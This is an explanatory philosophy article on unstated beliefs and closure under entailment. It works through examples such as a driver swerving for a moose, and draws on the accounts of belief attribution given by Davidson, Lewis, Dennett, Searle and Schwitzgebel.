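# Unstated beliefs: what agents can be said to believe beyond what they say, and whether belief is closed under entailment

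## What is an unstated belief, and when are beliefs closed under entailment?

An unstated belief is a belief that an agent holds but has not voiced, and often has never thought about. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal give the example of a driver who sees a moose in the road and swerves to avoid it. If someone asked her afterwards why she swerved, she would mention the moose, but not that it was larger than a golf ball. They think it fair to say that she believed this all the same. This seems right, because someone who thought the animal was the size of a marble would have had little reason to leave her lane.

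Philosophers use "belief" broadly. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, which need not involve faith, doubt or long reflection. A proposition is what a person believes or asserts, whether it is true or false and however it is worded. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Mundane beliefs that nobody voices raise two questions: what justifies saying that a person believes something she has never thought about, and where such attributions should stop. One proposition entails another when the second must be true if the first is. A person's beliefs entail infinitely many propositions, including some that no human could work out. Closure under entailment is the principle that she believes all of them.

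### Kinds of belief

The philosopher H. H. Price remarked in his Gifford Lectures that he had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he had not been thinking of the date all that time. This is a standing belief, which a person keeps while thinking of other things. An occurrent belief is one the person is thinking at the moment, such as a driver's belief that there is a moose ahead.

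A different distinction concerns what the mind stores. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who has learnt that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody has room to store each of these beliefs separately. Many philosophers therefore hold that the belief in eight planets is explicit, meaning that the agent stores or represents that very content, and that the others are tacit, meaning that the agent does not store them but they follow readily from what it does store. The driver's belief about the golf ball looks tacit. Philosophers disagree about how a mind can hold a belief without storing it. And because some consequences follow more readily than others, there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what she could merely derive.

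A disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief on considering the matter, falls on the other side of that blurry line. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek imagines Joe, who believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. Joe does not yet believe that the box holds 156 eggs, but he would a few seconds after someone raised the question.

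Telling a tacit belief from a disposition to believe is harder than defining them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person tacitly believes that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States if she had never considered the idea but would have assented to it had someone put it to her. That test alone counts too many propositions as tacit beliefs. Joe would also assent to "156 eggs" after a moment, but the question would have caused him to form the belief. A better sign may be whether the proposition guides the agent before anyone asks about it. The driver's steering already depends on the animal's being big, whereas Joe would have to multiply before he could tell whether one box was enough for an order of 150 eggs. This sign is imperfect too, since almost nothing anyone does depends on whether Ronald McDonald was ever president.

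Writers use the terms in this area inconsistently. Some use "dispositional" for standing beliefs, and others use it for tacit ones. Social psychologists use "implicit belief" for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses. A belief is unstated if the agent has not expressed it, however the agent holds it. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong but kept quiet had an unstated belief that was explicit and, no doubt, often occurrent.

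Nearly everyone believes that a moose is larger than a golf ball, so hardly anyone mentions it. This is a commonplace belief, which is different from a "common belief" in the technical sense. A group has a common belief when all its members believe something, all believe that they all believe it, and so on without end. Suppose every driver on a road has heard privately that the bridge ahead is icy, but each thinks the others have not heard. They all believe that the bridge is icy, but they have no common belief that it is. Conversely, a couple may have a common belief about which flowerpot hides the spare key, but the belief is not commonplace because few other people hold it.

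### Four closure principles

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* defines a set as closed under a relation if its members bear that relation only to other members. The set of true propositions is closed under entailment, because truths entail only truths. The set of false propositions is not, because the false proposition "moose are birds" entails the true proposition "moose are animals". To ask whether one agent's beliefs are closed under entailment, we need to distinguish four principles. In stating them, Bp means "the agent believes p", p ⊨ q means "p entails q", and p ∧ q means "p and q".

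1. Closure under entailment: the agent believes whatever any of its beliefs entails. If p ⊨ q, then Bp implies Bq.
2. Closure under logical equivalence: if two propositions entail each other, the agent believes both or neither. If p ⊨ q and q ⊨ p, then Bp if and only if Bq.
3. Closure under conjunction: an agent that believes two things believes them together. Bp and Bq imply B(p ∧ q).
4. Closure under recognised entailment: the agent believes what it recognises to follow from its beliefs. Bp and B(p ⊨ q) imply Bq.

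"Entails" has a strict sense here that covers mathematics. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* follows the philosopher Seth Yalcin in stating the first two principles in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The first principle covers every q that is true in all the worlds where p is true, and the second covers every q that is true in exactly the same worlds as p. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every world, so every belief entails it.

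Ordinary talk gives the first principle some support. Someone who thinks it is 8:30 pm presumably also thinks that it is evening, that it is not 4:30 and that it is not yet nine. If Amy expects October 31st to be a warm, cloudy Tuesday, she expects it to be a Tuesday. But Hoek gives three cases that count against the principle. The first is Joe, who has not done the sum about his 156 eggs. The second is Emma, who thinks that the car keys are nowhere in the house. It does not seem to follow that she thinks they are not in the second drawer of the little cabinet by the front door, since she may not have considered that drawer. The third is Robert Stalnaker's example of King William, who believed that he could avoid war with France but had no belief about avoiding nuclear war with France, because he lacked the concept. A theory that keeps the first principle despite such cases makes every believer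 logically omniscient, which means that they believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe.

Emma's case is the least secure of these. Neither she nor the driver has considered the proposition in question, yet the driver is credited with the belief and Emma is not. Perhaps this is because Emma may well go and look in the drawer if somebody mentions it, whereas mentioning golf balls won't make the driver reconsider the size of the moose.

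Closure under equivalence looks milder than closure under entailment, but it seems to fail when the equivalence takes work to see. If the driver believes that the moose is larger than the golf ball, she surely believes that the golf ball is smaller than the moose, and it is natural to call this one belief in two wordings. The equivalence is harder to see in an example from Kipper and colleagues, in which Chip believes that the security code on his debit card is 107. Necessarily, 107 is the 28th prime number, so "the code is 107" and "the code is the 28th prime" are true in the same possible worlds. Yet Chip can plainly believe the first without believing the second.

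The second principle, closure under equivalence, implies the first, closure under entailment, if we assume that a person who believes a conjunction believes its parts. Almost everyone accepts this assumption. If Jill thinks that tigers and zebras are striped, for example, she thinks that tigers are striped. Now suppose that p entails q. Then p is equivalent to p ∧ q, so by the second principle an agent that believes p also believes p ∧ q. By the assumption about conjunctions, the agent then believes q. This is closure under entailment, so the earlier examples of the eggs and drawers apply here too. As Hoek points out, anyone who rejects the first principle must therefore reject either the second or the assumption about conjunctions.

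Conversely, under the conjunction principle, someone who believes A and believes B also believes their conjunction. Explanations of action routinely rely on this principle. The driver swerved left because she believed that there was a moose ahead and that the left lane was clear. Neither belief alone would have made her swerve left. Her belief that the moose is larger than a golf ball also depends on the principle, if it is to follow from her other beliefs. "That is a moose" does not strictly entail "that is larger than a golf ball", because a moose smaller than a golf ball is not a contradiction. She would have to combine what she sees with a further belief about the size of the animal and the size of golf balls.

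People do sometimes fail to put their beliefs together, though. In another of Hoek's examples, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has not yet formed the belief that his Wednesday night is taken. He looks in his diary and comes to believe that he is free that night, which makes his beliefs inconsistent. Joe has merely been slow to combine his beliefs, but in a lottery it seems right not to combine them. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a million tickets are on sale and exactly one must win. It is plausible that I am justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, but I am not justified in believing that they all will.

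The remaining principle, closure under recognised entailment, is the most plausible. Price, in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, counted drawing inferences from a proposition among the manifestations of believing it, and it would be odd to say that someone believes p, sees that q follows, and has no inclination to accept q. But someone can be inclined to accept q without yet believing it. A woman may know that she has ten fingers, and know that if she has ten fingers the number of her fingers is not prime, but not bother to draw the conclusion. The example was designed to test a principle about knowledge, but it applies here because she hasn't formed the belief that the number of her fingers is not prime.

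Whether the fourth principle holds depends on what "recognises" means. A student may believe that p entails q because a teacher told her so, without understanding why, and may never connect this with her belief that p. If "recognises" means that she sees, while considering p, that q has to be true, the principle is much harder to refute, but it also applies to fewer cases. It would not by itself imply that the driver has her belief about the golf ball, since she didn't think of any entailment involving golf balls.

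Most philosophical writing on closure is about knowledge, not belief. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* states the principle roughly as the claim that if you know p, and believe q because p implies it, then you know q. Fred Dretske's counterexample is a zoo visitor who sees a zebra and knows that it is one. It follows that the animal is not a mule in disguise, but Dretske denied that she knows this, since she has done nothing to rule out a disguise. Robert Nozick reached similar verdicts by requiring that a person who knows something would not have believed it had it been false. He used them against the sceptic's argument that nobody knows she is not a handless brain in a vat, and so nobody knows that she has hands. In all these cases the person believes the conclusion and the dispute is over whether her belief amounts to knowledge, whereas with Joe's eggs the dispute is over whether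 there is a belief at all. One can consistently accept closure for knowledge in Alspector-Kelly's form and reject all four principles above.

### Three questions about closure

"Is belief closed under entailment?" can be a question about what agents do believe, what they ought to believe, or what an interpreter may credit them with believing. Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief* describes a case in which these questions have different answers. Ada and Beth are arguing about who murdered the gardener, and Beth insists that the butler is innocent. Ada reminds her that she has already admitted that the culprit was on the staff and over six feet tall, and that only the butler fits that description. Beth's beliefs imply that the butler did it, but at that moment she does not believe that he did. Ada is telling her that she ought to believe it, or at least that what she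 has said commits her to it.

On the factual question, all four principles are false if they allow no exceptions, but weaker versions may be true. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, often treat it as characteristic of belief that reflecting on premises from which p straightforwardly follows typically causes the belief that p. The word "typically" allows for exceptions such as Beth. Nick Zangwill has proposed instead that it is essential to belief that someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, should believe q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the difference between the two claims, which affects what can count as evidence. Experiments showing that people often miss simple consequences would be evidence against the functionalist generalisation but not against Zangwill's claim, because people often fail to do what they should.

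It is hard to say exactly what this "should" requires. *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001), from an earlier edition of the same encyclopedia, mentions the idea that it is rational to believe anything that follows from what it is rational to believe. As a permission, this is attractive for a single premise, but the lottery makes it doubtful for a million premises. As a duty, it is absurd, because the driver's beliefs entail endless things like "the moose is larger than a golf ball or Lisbon is in Peru", and she has only half a second to steer. Someone who notices a consequence of her beliefs can also reasonably revise them instead of accepting it, as Beth could by deciding that she was wrong about the culprit's height. How much of the requirement remains also depends on what belief is. Jovićević's *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief* considers the proposal that belief needs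 only weak evidence, is relative to a question and is sometimes a matter of guessing, and treats as open whether rationality then requires closure under rules of inference.

Which beliefs an interpreter may attribute to someone seems to depend on the interpreter's purpose. Ada is holding Beth to her word, so she may treat the butler's guilt as part of Beth's position. A detective who wants to predict whether Beth will let the butler into the house tonight should not assume that she believes he is guilty. Attributing too many beliefs can also make an action harder to explain. Hoek observes that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who does not already believe all the consequences of her beliefs, so an interpreter who assumes the customer already believes every correct sum cannot explain the purchase. Attributing too few beliefs can cause the same problem. An interpreter who won't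 attribute to the driver any belief about the animal's size cannot explain why she swerved.

Some philosophers would deny that the interpreter's question is separate from the factual one. Daniel Dennett holds that an agent believes p if attributing that belief, along with others, effectively captures a pattern in the agent's behaviour. For the driver to believe that the moose is larger than a golf ball is then just for a good interpretation of her to include that belief. Philosophers who take beliefs to be representations in the head have to allow that an interpretation could predict everything she does and still be wrong about what she believes.

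## Why does explaining behaviour require beliefs that nobody has voiced?

If someone asks the driver why she swerved, "there was a moose" sounds like a complete answer. But a hunter who sees a moose may stop the car and reach for his rifle, and a photographer may pull over and wind down the window. The moose explains the swerve only given a good deal else about the driver, most of which she will never mention. Spelled out, the argument for attributing unvoiced beliefs to her goes like this:

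1. To explain an action by the agent's reasons is to cite something she believed and something she wanted.
2. One belief and one desire are never enough, because what it makes sense to do depends on what else she believes.
3. So the explanation needs further beliefs as premises.
4. Most of these are commonplace, and people do not state what everyone takes for granted.
5. So anyone who explains an action relies on beliefs that the agent has not voiced.

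The first step follows Donald Davidson, who explained actions by their "primary reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as a belief paired with a desire or some other favourable attitude. The driver's primary reason might be her belief that there is a moose ahead and her desire not to get hurt.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued for the second step in 1957, against philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the behaviour it produces. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in Uttoxeter market-place as a penance. Johnson may have begun by waiting for a threatened shower, and an onlooker who did not know about the penance could hardly have told from his behaviour that he expected rain. A belief and a desire together still do not settle what someone will do. A driver who sees a moose and wants to avoid injury will brake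 if she thinks she can stop in time, but drive straight on if she thinks the moose is made of paper.

To get from the driver's desire to stay unhurt to her swerve, an interpreter needs to suppose that she believed roughly the following:

- There is a moose ahead in my lane.
- It is big, heavy and solid enough that hitting it would hurt me.
- It will not get out of the way in time.
- I cannot stop before I reach it.
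- Turning the wheel to the left will take the car past it.
- The left lane is clear, and the road there will hold the car.
- Nothing worse than hitting a moose will happen to me there.

She would voice the first of these and perhaps the fourth. If she added that moose are solid, her listener would wonder why she had mentioned it. The list could also continue, with beliefs such as that the moose is not about to explode and that the steering wheel will not come off, and the argument doesn't determine where it should end.

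The third step, that the explanation needs the driver's belief that moose are heavy and not only the fact that they are, is the most open to doubt. Some facts do help explain what happened whether or not she believes them, as the grip of the tyres helps explain why the car went left. But she turned the wheel because of how heavy she took the animal to be. She would have turned it just the same for a convincing paper moose, and if she had mistaken a real moose for a paper one, she might have driven into it.

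The swerve does not directly require a belief about golf balls, though, and the argument leaves open whether the driver stores any of these beliefs.

### How interpreters supply the missing beliefs

An interpreter could try asking the driver about each premise, but to understand her answers he would already have to assume a lot about what she believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates this with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You know only that he holds the sentence true, which depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes.

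If you do not know a stranger's language, you need to know what their sentences mean to work out what they believe, but you also need to know what they believe to work out what their sentences mean. Davidson's solution is to begin by assuming agreement. The interpreter takes the sentences that the stranger accepts to be true in the circumstances, as she herself judges them, and allows for errors that she can explain. This is the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters had no alternative, because to understand other people we have to count them "right in most matters". He later admitted that the name was a misnomer, since he did not mean that interpreters should be kind.

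Davidson also held that people can disagree only against a background of agreement. Suppose the driver's passenger insists that the animal was a horse. They disagree about the animal only if they both think that there was one, that it was on that stretch of road, and that a horse is not a kind of moose. If the driver then said that moose have wheels and engines, the passenger would no longer think they disagreed about an animal and would wonder what she meant by "moose". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* attributes to Davidson the general view that it makes no sense to ascribe a single belief to someone except against a large background of other beliefs.

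This is a good reason to credit the driver with many beliefs that she shares with everyone else, but it gives no way to decide whether she holds any particular one. Assuming agreement also gives the wrong result when people have different evidence. For example, an interpreter should not start by assuming that a medieval farmer thinks the earth goes round the sun. Davidson's allowance for explicable error covers such cases, but he says little about how to apply it.

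David Lewis gave a more detailed account, which began, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*, as a response to Davidson. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and his whole physical history. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was not describing a method that anyone could follow. He wanted to know how the physical facts about a person settle the facts about his mind, to the extent that they do. He proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

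- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe, and wants what he ought to want, given his life so far.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, nothing else he could have done had a higher expected utility by his own lights.
- Truthfulness: Karl tries to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expects the people he talks to to do likewise.
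- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of charity can account for the farmer's beliefs because it requires a shared way of learning from experience rather than agreement. The same method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to approximately our beliefs, and would lead from the evidence of the person being interpreted to approximately theirs. The farmer has never heard Copernicus's arguments, so the method leads him to believe that the sun goes round the earth. He has walked on floors all his life, so it also leads him to believe that floors bear weight, although he has never said so.

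Lewis preferred to settle all of Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalisation, and to work out what Karl's words mean afterwards. At the first stage, Karl's speech is just one more kind of behaviour to explain. Lewis thought that a method modelled on Davidson's put too much weight on language. If he is right, an interpreter attributes voiced and unvoiced beliefs together to make sense of everything the person does, and does not have to work out the unvoiced ones from the voiced ones.

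Lewis (1983) argues in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the constraints can fit even people who behave oddly, such as a driver who sees the moose and freezes at the wheel. He holds that the best interpretation of a person comes from the scheme that works best for their kind as a whole, and he compares the person to a defective pocket calculator. If a hardware state means, in that model generally, that a particular number is in register 17, then it means the same in the faulty machine, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Likewise, the frozen driver may be in a state that makes most people swerve, in which case she believes what they believe.

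Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, approaches the attribution of beliefs through prediction, and distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the object's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the object will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

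Dennett's main rule for filling in beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. People apply a rule like this with some confidence. If a man watched someone load a gun and later claims he didn't know it was loaded, nobody will believe him without an extraordinary story. The restriction to relevant truths excludes a lot. Dennett says he does not usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, although he could easily find it out. He admits that the rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget even important things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. Attributing a false belief requires a special account of how it arose, but even that account consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the bar stool is right that he is in a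 bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

By this rule, the driver believes that the moose is large and that it is in her lane, but probably has no belief about how many birch trees are behind it. The golf ball is not relevant to her interests, so an interpreter can include a belief about it only by also counting the consequences of her beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply and hold no contradictory pairs of beliefs, then revises this downward when circumstances require it. An interpreter who does this need not list infinitely many consequences, because he cares only whether the agent will reach the ones that bear on her current situation. Closure under entailment is a working assumption here, and it does not commit Dennett to the claim that anyone's beliefs are actually closed.

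Dennett illustrates the strategy with a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen and says, "You're coming home early?", then asks the caller, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. Someone listening in the kitchen can predict that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could make the same prediction only by calculating each turn of the wheel and each near miss at a junction. The listener instead assumes things that nobody mentioned, such as that the caller knows shops sell wine and will want to get back into the car after buying it.

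If predicting behaviour successfully were enough to show belief, too many things would seem to count as believers. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which we could say believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. He replies that we already knew it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, whereas attributing beliefs to people gives us predictions that we had no other practical way of making. Dennett also holds, for machines as well as people, that a good interpretation settles what an agent believes. The argument about the driver does not depend on this view, because someone who thinks that beliefs are states of the brain can still use Dennett's rule to guess which ones a person has.

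### One choice, many explanations

A single action usually fits more than one combination of beliefs and desires. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella counts as 2, and a person carries one whenever her credence in rain (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) multiplied by the benefit of staying dry exceeds 2. Nora's credence in rain is 0.5, and the benefit of staying dry is 6 for her. Iris's credence is 0.25, but the benefit is 12 because she is wearing suede shoes. The product is 3 in both cases, so both women carry umbrellas.

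Nora: 0.5 × 6 = 3

Iris: 0.25 × 12 = 3

Both figures exceed 2, so both women carry umbrellas, and someone who sees them cannot tell which is more confident that it will rain. Watching what they do with heavier or lighter umbrellas would not help, because each will carry any umbrella whose inconvenience is below 3 and leave behind any whose inconvenience is above 3.

To tell Nora and Iris apart, an interpreter needs choices that depend on only their credence in rain or only the benefit they get from staying dry. He could test the benefit by seeing what they do when they are sure to get wet. If a sprinkler will drench them both unless they pay for cover, Nora will pay up to 6 and Iris up to 12, so at a price of 8 only Iris will pay. He could test their credences by offering them a bet. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if it rains is worth 5 on average to Nora and 2.5 to Iris, so only Nora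 will buy it.

These tests also assume that the women expect the bookmaker to pay up, for example, and don't dislike gambling. Less obviously, they assume that money is worth the same to the women whether or not it rains. Suppose instead that Iris values money three times as much in the rain, because she would need a taxi to save her shoes. If she buys the ticket, she has a 0.25 chance of gaining 6, which counts for 18, and a 0.75 chance of losing 4. Her average gain is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, so she buys it as well. She will now accept the same bets on rain as Nora, whatever the price and prize, although she still thinks rain is only half as likely as Nora does.

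An interpreter then needs something besides the women's bets. One option is Lewis's principle of charity. If both women have read the same forecast of a 50% chance of rain, and nothing in Iris's past would make her distrust forecasts, the interpreter should attribute a credence of about 0.5 to both and explain any remaining differences by what they want. Another option is to ask Iris whether she thinks it will rain. By Lewis's manifestation principle, her answer is good evidence as long as she has no reason to lie.

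Philosophers disagree about whether the constraints always leave one right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the pessimistic view to W. V. Quine, who argued that there is never a uniquely correct account of what someone means and believes. Lewis accepted that there may be several equally good compromises when no interpretation fits all the constraints, but he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit them all perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes. If someone proved that the constraints found so far allowed this, he would conclude that there were more to find. He called this his credo and did not claim to have an argument for it. Dennett allows that rival interpretations might be equally good, in which case there would be no further fact about which was correct, though he thinks this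 hardly ever matters in practice for human beings.

When several interpretations tie for best, one option Lewis mentions in the *Postscripts* is to attribute only what they agree on. This would preserve most commonplace beliefs. The rival interpretations of the woman with the umbrella differ over how likely she thinks rain is, but they agree that she thinks umbrellas keep rain off. An interpreter who instead supposed that she was returning the umbrella to a friend would need to attribute different commonplace beliefs, such as that the friend will still be at the same address.

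### Does the background consist of beliefs?

Several philosophers accept that every action has a background but deny that it consists of beliefs. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), called it the Background and argued that it consists of abilities and ways of dealing with the world, which do not represent anything. Someone who intends to run for president takes it for granted that elections happen at or near the surface of the earth and that people vote only when they are awake. Searle thought it strange to list these with the candidate's real beliefs, such as that larger states have more electoral votes. He also described a beginner skier who follows the instruction to lean forward. He argued that as she improves, her body takes over and she no longer needs the instruction, rather than continuing to follow it faster and unconsciously.

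In the notes published as *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared propositions that we never question to the hinges on which a door turns, because they have to stay fixed if we are to doubt anything else. He does not check that he still has two feet before he gets up from a chair, and he wrote that there is no reason why he doesn't: "This is how I act." Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that know-how cannot in general be knowledge of propositions. If doing something intelligently required first considering a proposition about how to do it, then considering that proposition intelligently would require first considering another, and so on without end.

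These arguments do remove some items from the driver's list. Her belief that turning the wheel left takes the car left may just be a skill. The case is clearer for cyclists, who begin a left turn at speed by briefly pushing the handlebars to the right. Many deny that they do this, so an interpreter who credited them with believing it would be mistaking a skill for a belief they reject.

Searle's reply is much less convincing for the size of the moose. Skill explains how the driver swerves but not why, since she has the same skill on an empty road and does not swerve there. Her taking the moose to be large also has features typical of beliefs. Its effect on her actions depends on what she wants. To photograph the moose she would step back to fit it in, and to shoot it she would choose a heavier bullet. It would change if she learnt that the moose was an advertisement, and it can be false.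 This seems to be enough for belief in the philosophers' broad sense. The regress argument does not apply to it either. Ryle showed that not everything behind an action can be a proposition that the agent considers first, but the driver can believe that the moose is large without considering it first.

Wittgenstein's hinges are harder to classify. The driver assumes that objects don't vanish when she blinks, and nothing that happens on an ordinary road would count for her as evidence that they do, so this assumption doesn't respond to evidence as her opinion about the moose does. Someone who reserves the word "belief" for attitudes that respond to evidence could exclude the assumption, but would still need it, under another name, to explain why she swerved. The choice affects closure because only something that can be true or false can entail anything. The more of the background consists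 of mere abilities, which are neither true nor false, the fewer consequences an agent's beliefs will have.

### When words and conduct conflict

The driver would happily accept the unvoiced beliefs discussed so far if somebody mentioned them. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes someone who would not. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and often. But when she looks round a new class, the black students never look bright to her, and an insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from one of them. This affects her grading and how she runs discussions. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced of a black applicant's ability than of a white applicant's. She may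 know all this about herself and be trying to change.

Someone who heard only Juliet's arguments would say that she believes in equality, but someone who had to explain her conduct without hearing them might attribute the opposite belief to her. Schwitzgebel describes four answers that other philosophers have given to such cases. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler count only the judgement she endorses as her belief, while David Hunter identifies her belief from her conduct. Darrell Rowbottom holds that she switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler holds that someone like Juliet has both.

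Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that Juliet believes in equality or to deny it. He holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. He quotes Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater will tell himself and others so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. Someone can lack one of these dispositions and still have the belief if something else explains the gap. For example, a man who fails to warn the other skaters because he would enjoy watching them fall in still believes that the ice is thin. But if every gap could be excused in this way, we could attribute any belief to anyone. So some people must have only part of the cluster, and Juliet is one of them. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that runs reliably except just after printing. If asked whether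 the computer is stable, a careful owner will say when it crashes and when it does not.

Gendler attributes Juliet's racist reactions to alief, a different kind of state from belief. Aliefs govern habits and automatic responses, while beliefs govern responses that are sensitive to evidence and argument. The driver's half-second swerve is also automatic, so it may not be good evidence of what she believes. But she would readily agree afterwards that the moose was large, so her considered opinion matches her reflex. An interpreter who relies on quick reactions alone cannot check for this match.

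Zimmerman supports the same side by considering how we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly goes to throw something away where the bin used to be, it would be out of place to call him ignorant or to argue with him about where the bin is, as we might if he really believed that it had not moved. Schwitzgebel agrees, but thinks that other reactions support the opposite view. We can fairly criticise Juliet for being biased in her assumptions about black people's intelligence, and we cannot praise her for deep egalitarian convictions. This seems right, and it is hard to see how a plain "yes" or "no" would account for both halves of it. Dennett reaches a similar conclusion. He says that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, the intentional strategy yields no clear and stable interpretation, and that there is then no fact about exactly what they believe.

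Schwitzgebel allows a simple answer about what Juliet believes when the purpose is narrow enough. Someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality. A black student advising another about whether to take Juliet's class can fairly say that Juliet does not think black people are as smart as white people.

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, gives much more weight to the purposes for which we attribute beliefs. In his example, a priest and a deacon are discussing how to counsel a woman in their parish. She has said in bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The priest and the deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but they disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that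 she does not. The priest concludes that she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief.

Curry uses the story against earlier forms of interpretationism, the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as rational. Davidson and Dennett each judge interpretations by a single norm. For Davidson, the right interpretation is the one that makes the woman most intelligible as a rational agent, so either the priest or the deacon is mistaken. For Dennett, it is the one that best predicts what she will do, and there is no fact of the matter about which man is right only if both predict her equally well over the long run. Drawing on work in philosophy and psychology, Curry argues that people follow many norms when they attribute beliefs, and that their practices vary between cultures. He concludes that the priest and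 the deacon may both be right, each relative to his own model of what it is to believe such a thing.

The variety of norms does not establish this by itself, since people also estimate distances in different ways and some of them get the distance wrong. Curry adds in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023) that only an interpreter's model makes a mixed set of dispositions count as one belief. He compares this to the way a peach is nutritious only in relation to the digestive systems of those who eat it, although its chemistry would be the same without them. A philosopher who thinks that a belief is an inner state with its own causes and effects will reject the analogy and hold that whether the woman has the belief depends on her mind, whoever is asking.

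The choice of norm makes little difference to most commonplace beliefs. The priest and the deacon disagree about the resurrection, but if the woman hesitated at the church door, neither would explain her hesitation by supposing that she doubted the floor would hold her.

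## Are unstated beliefs stored, derived or only patterns of disposition?

An interpreter has to credit the driver with a belief about the size of the moose to explain her swerve, but this does not settle what it is for her to have that belief. It might be to have a record of it in memory, to be able to work it out quickly from other things she remembers, or just to act and react like someone who believes it. She would need far too many records to have a separate one for everything she believes, which is the simplest view.

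Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives an example similar to the eight planets. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, and presumably also that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these if asked, would be surprised to find one false, and relies on them when she opens the fridge without bracing for bottles to fall out.

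The problem arises even with finitely many beliefs. Cynthia also has beliefs about where the beer is, what brand it is, how much it cost and how long it has been there, in every combination and at every level of detail. Schwitzgebel imagines nine such variables with ten possible values each, which gives a billion closely related beliefs. If she stored even 1% of them, she would need ten million records.

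### Stored beliefs and their easy consequences

Representationalism is the view that to believe p is, in the standard case, to have a stored representation with the content p. Schwitzgebel (2022), a critic of the view, thinks it is probably the dominant one among philosophers, as he writes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. Its best-known defender, Jerry Fodor, took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a robot that stores a sentence in machine code meaning that water is H₂O, and retrieves it when someone asks what water is made of. To believe the sentence, the robot must also use it as a believer would, for example in drawing conclusions and making plans, since it could store a whole novel without believing any of it.

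Representationalists usually answer the problem of number by saying that Cynthia stores only a few core beliefs, her explicit ones, and that the rest are tacit. Suppose she has stored that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. It follows that there are fewer than five such bottles there, fewer than six, and so on. If she has also stored that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that the door is part of the fridge, it follows that there is cheap beer in the fridge. A few stored beliefs can support an unlimited number of tacit ones, as long as Cynthia can derive them quickly.

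Much depends on what "swiftly derivable" means. Hartry Field, in *Mental Representation* (1978), appealed to the obvious consequences of what a person has stored. William Lycan, in *Tacit Belief* (1986), considered how to distinguish tacit beliefs from propositions that someone is merely disposed to believe.

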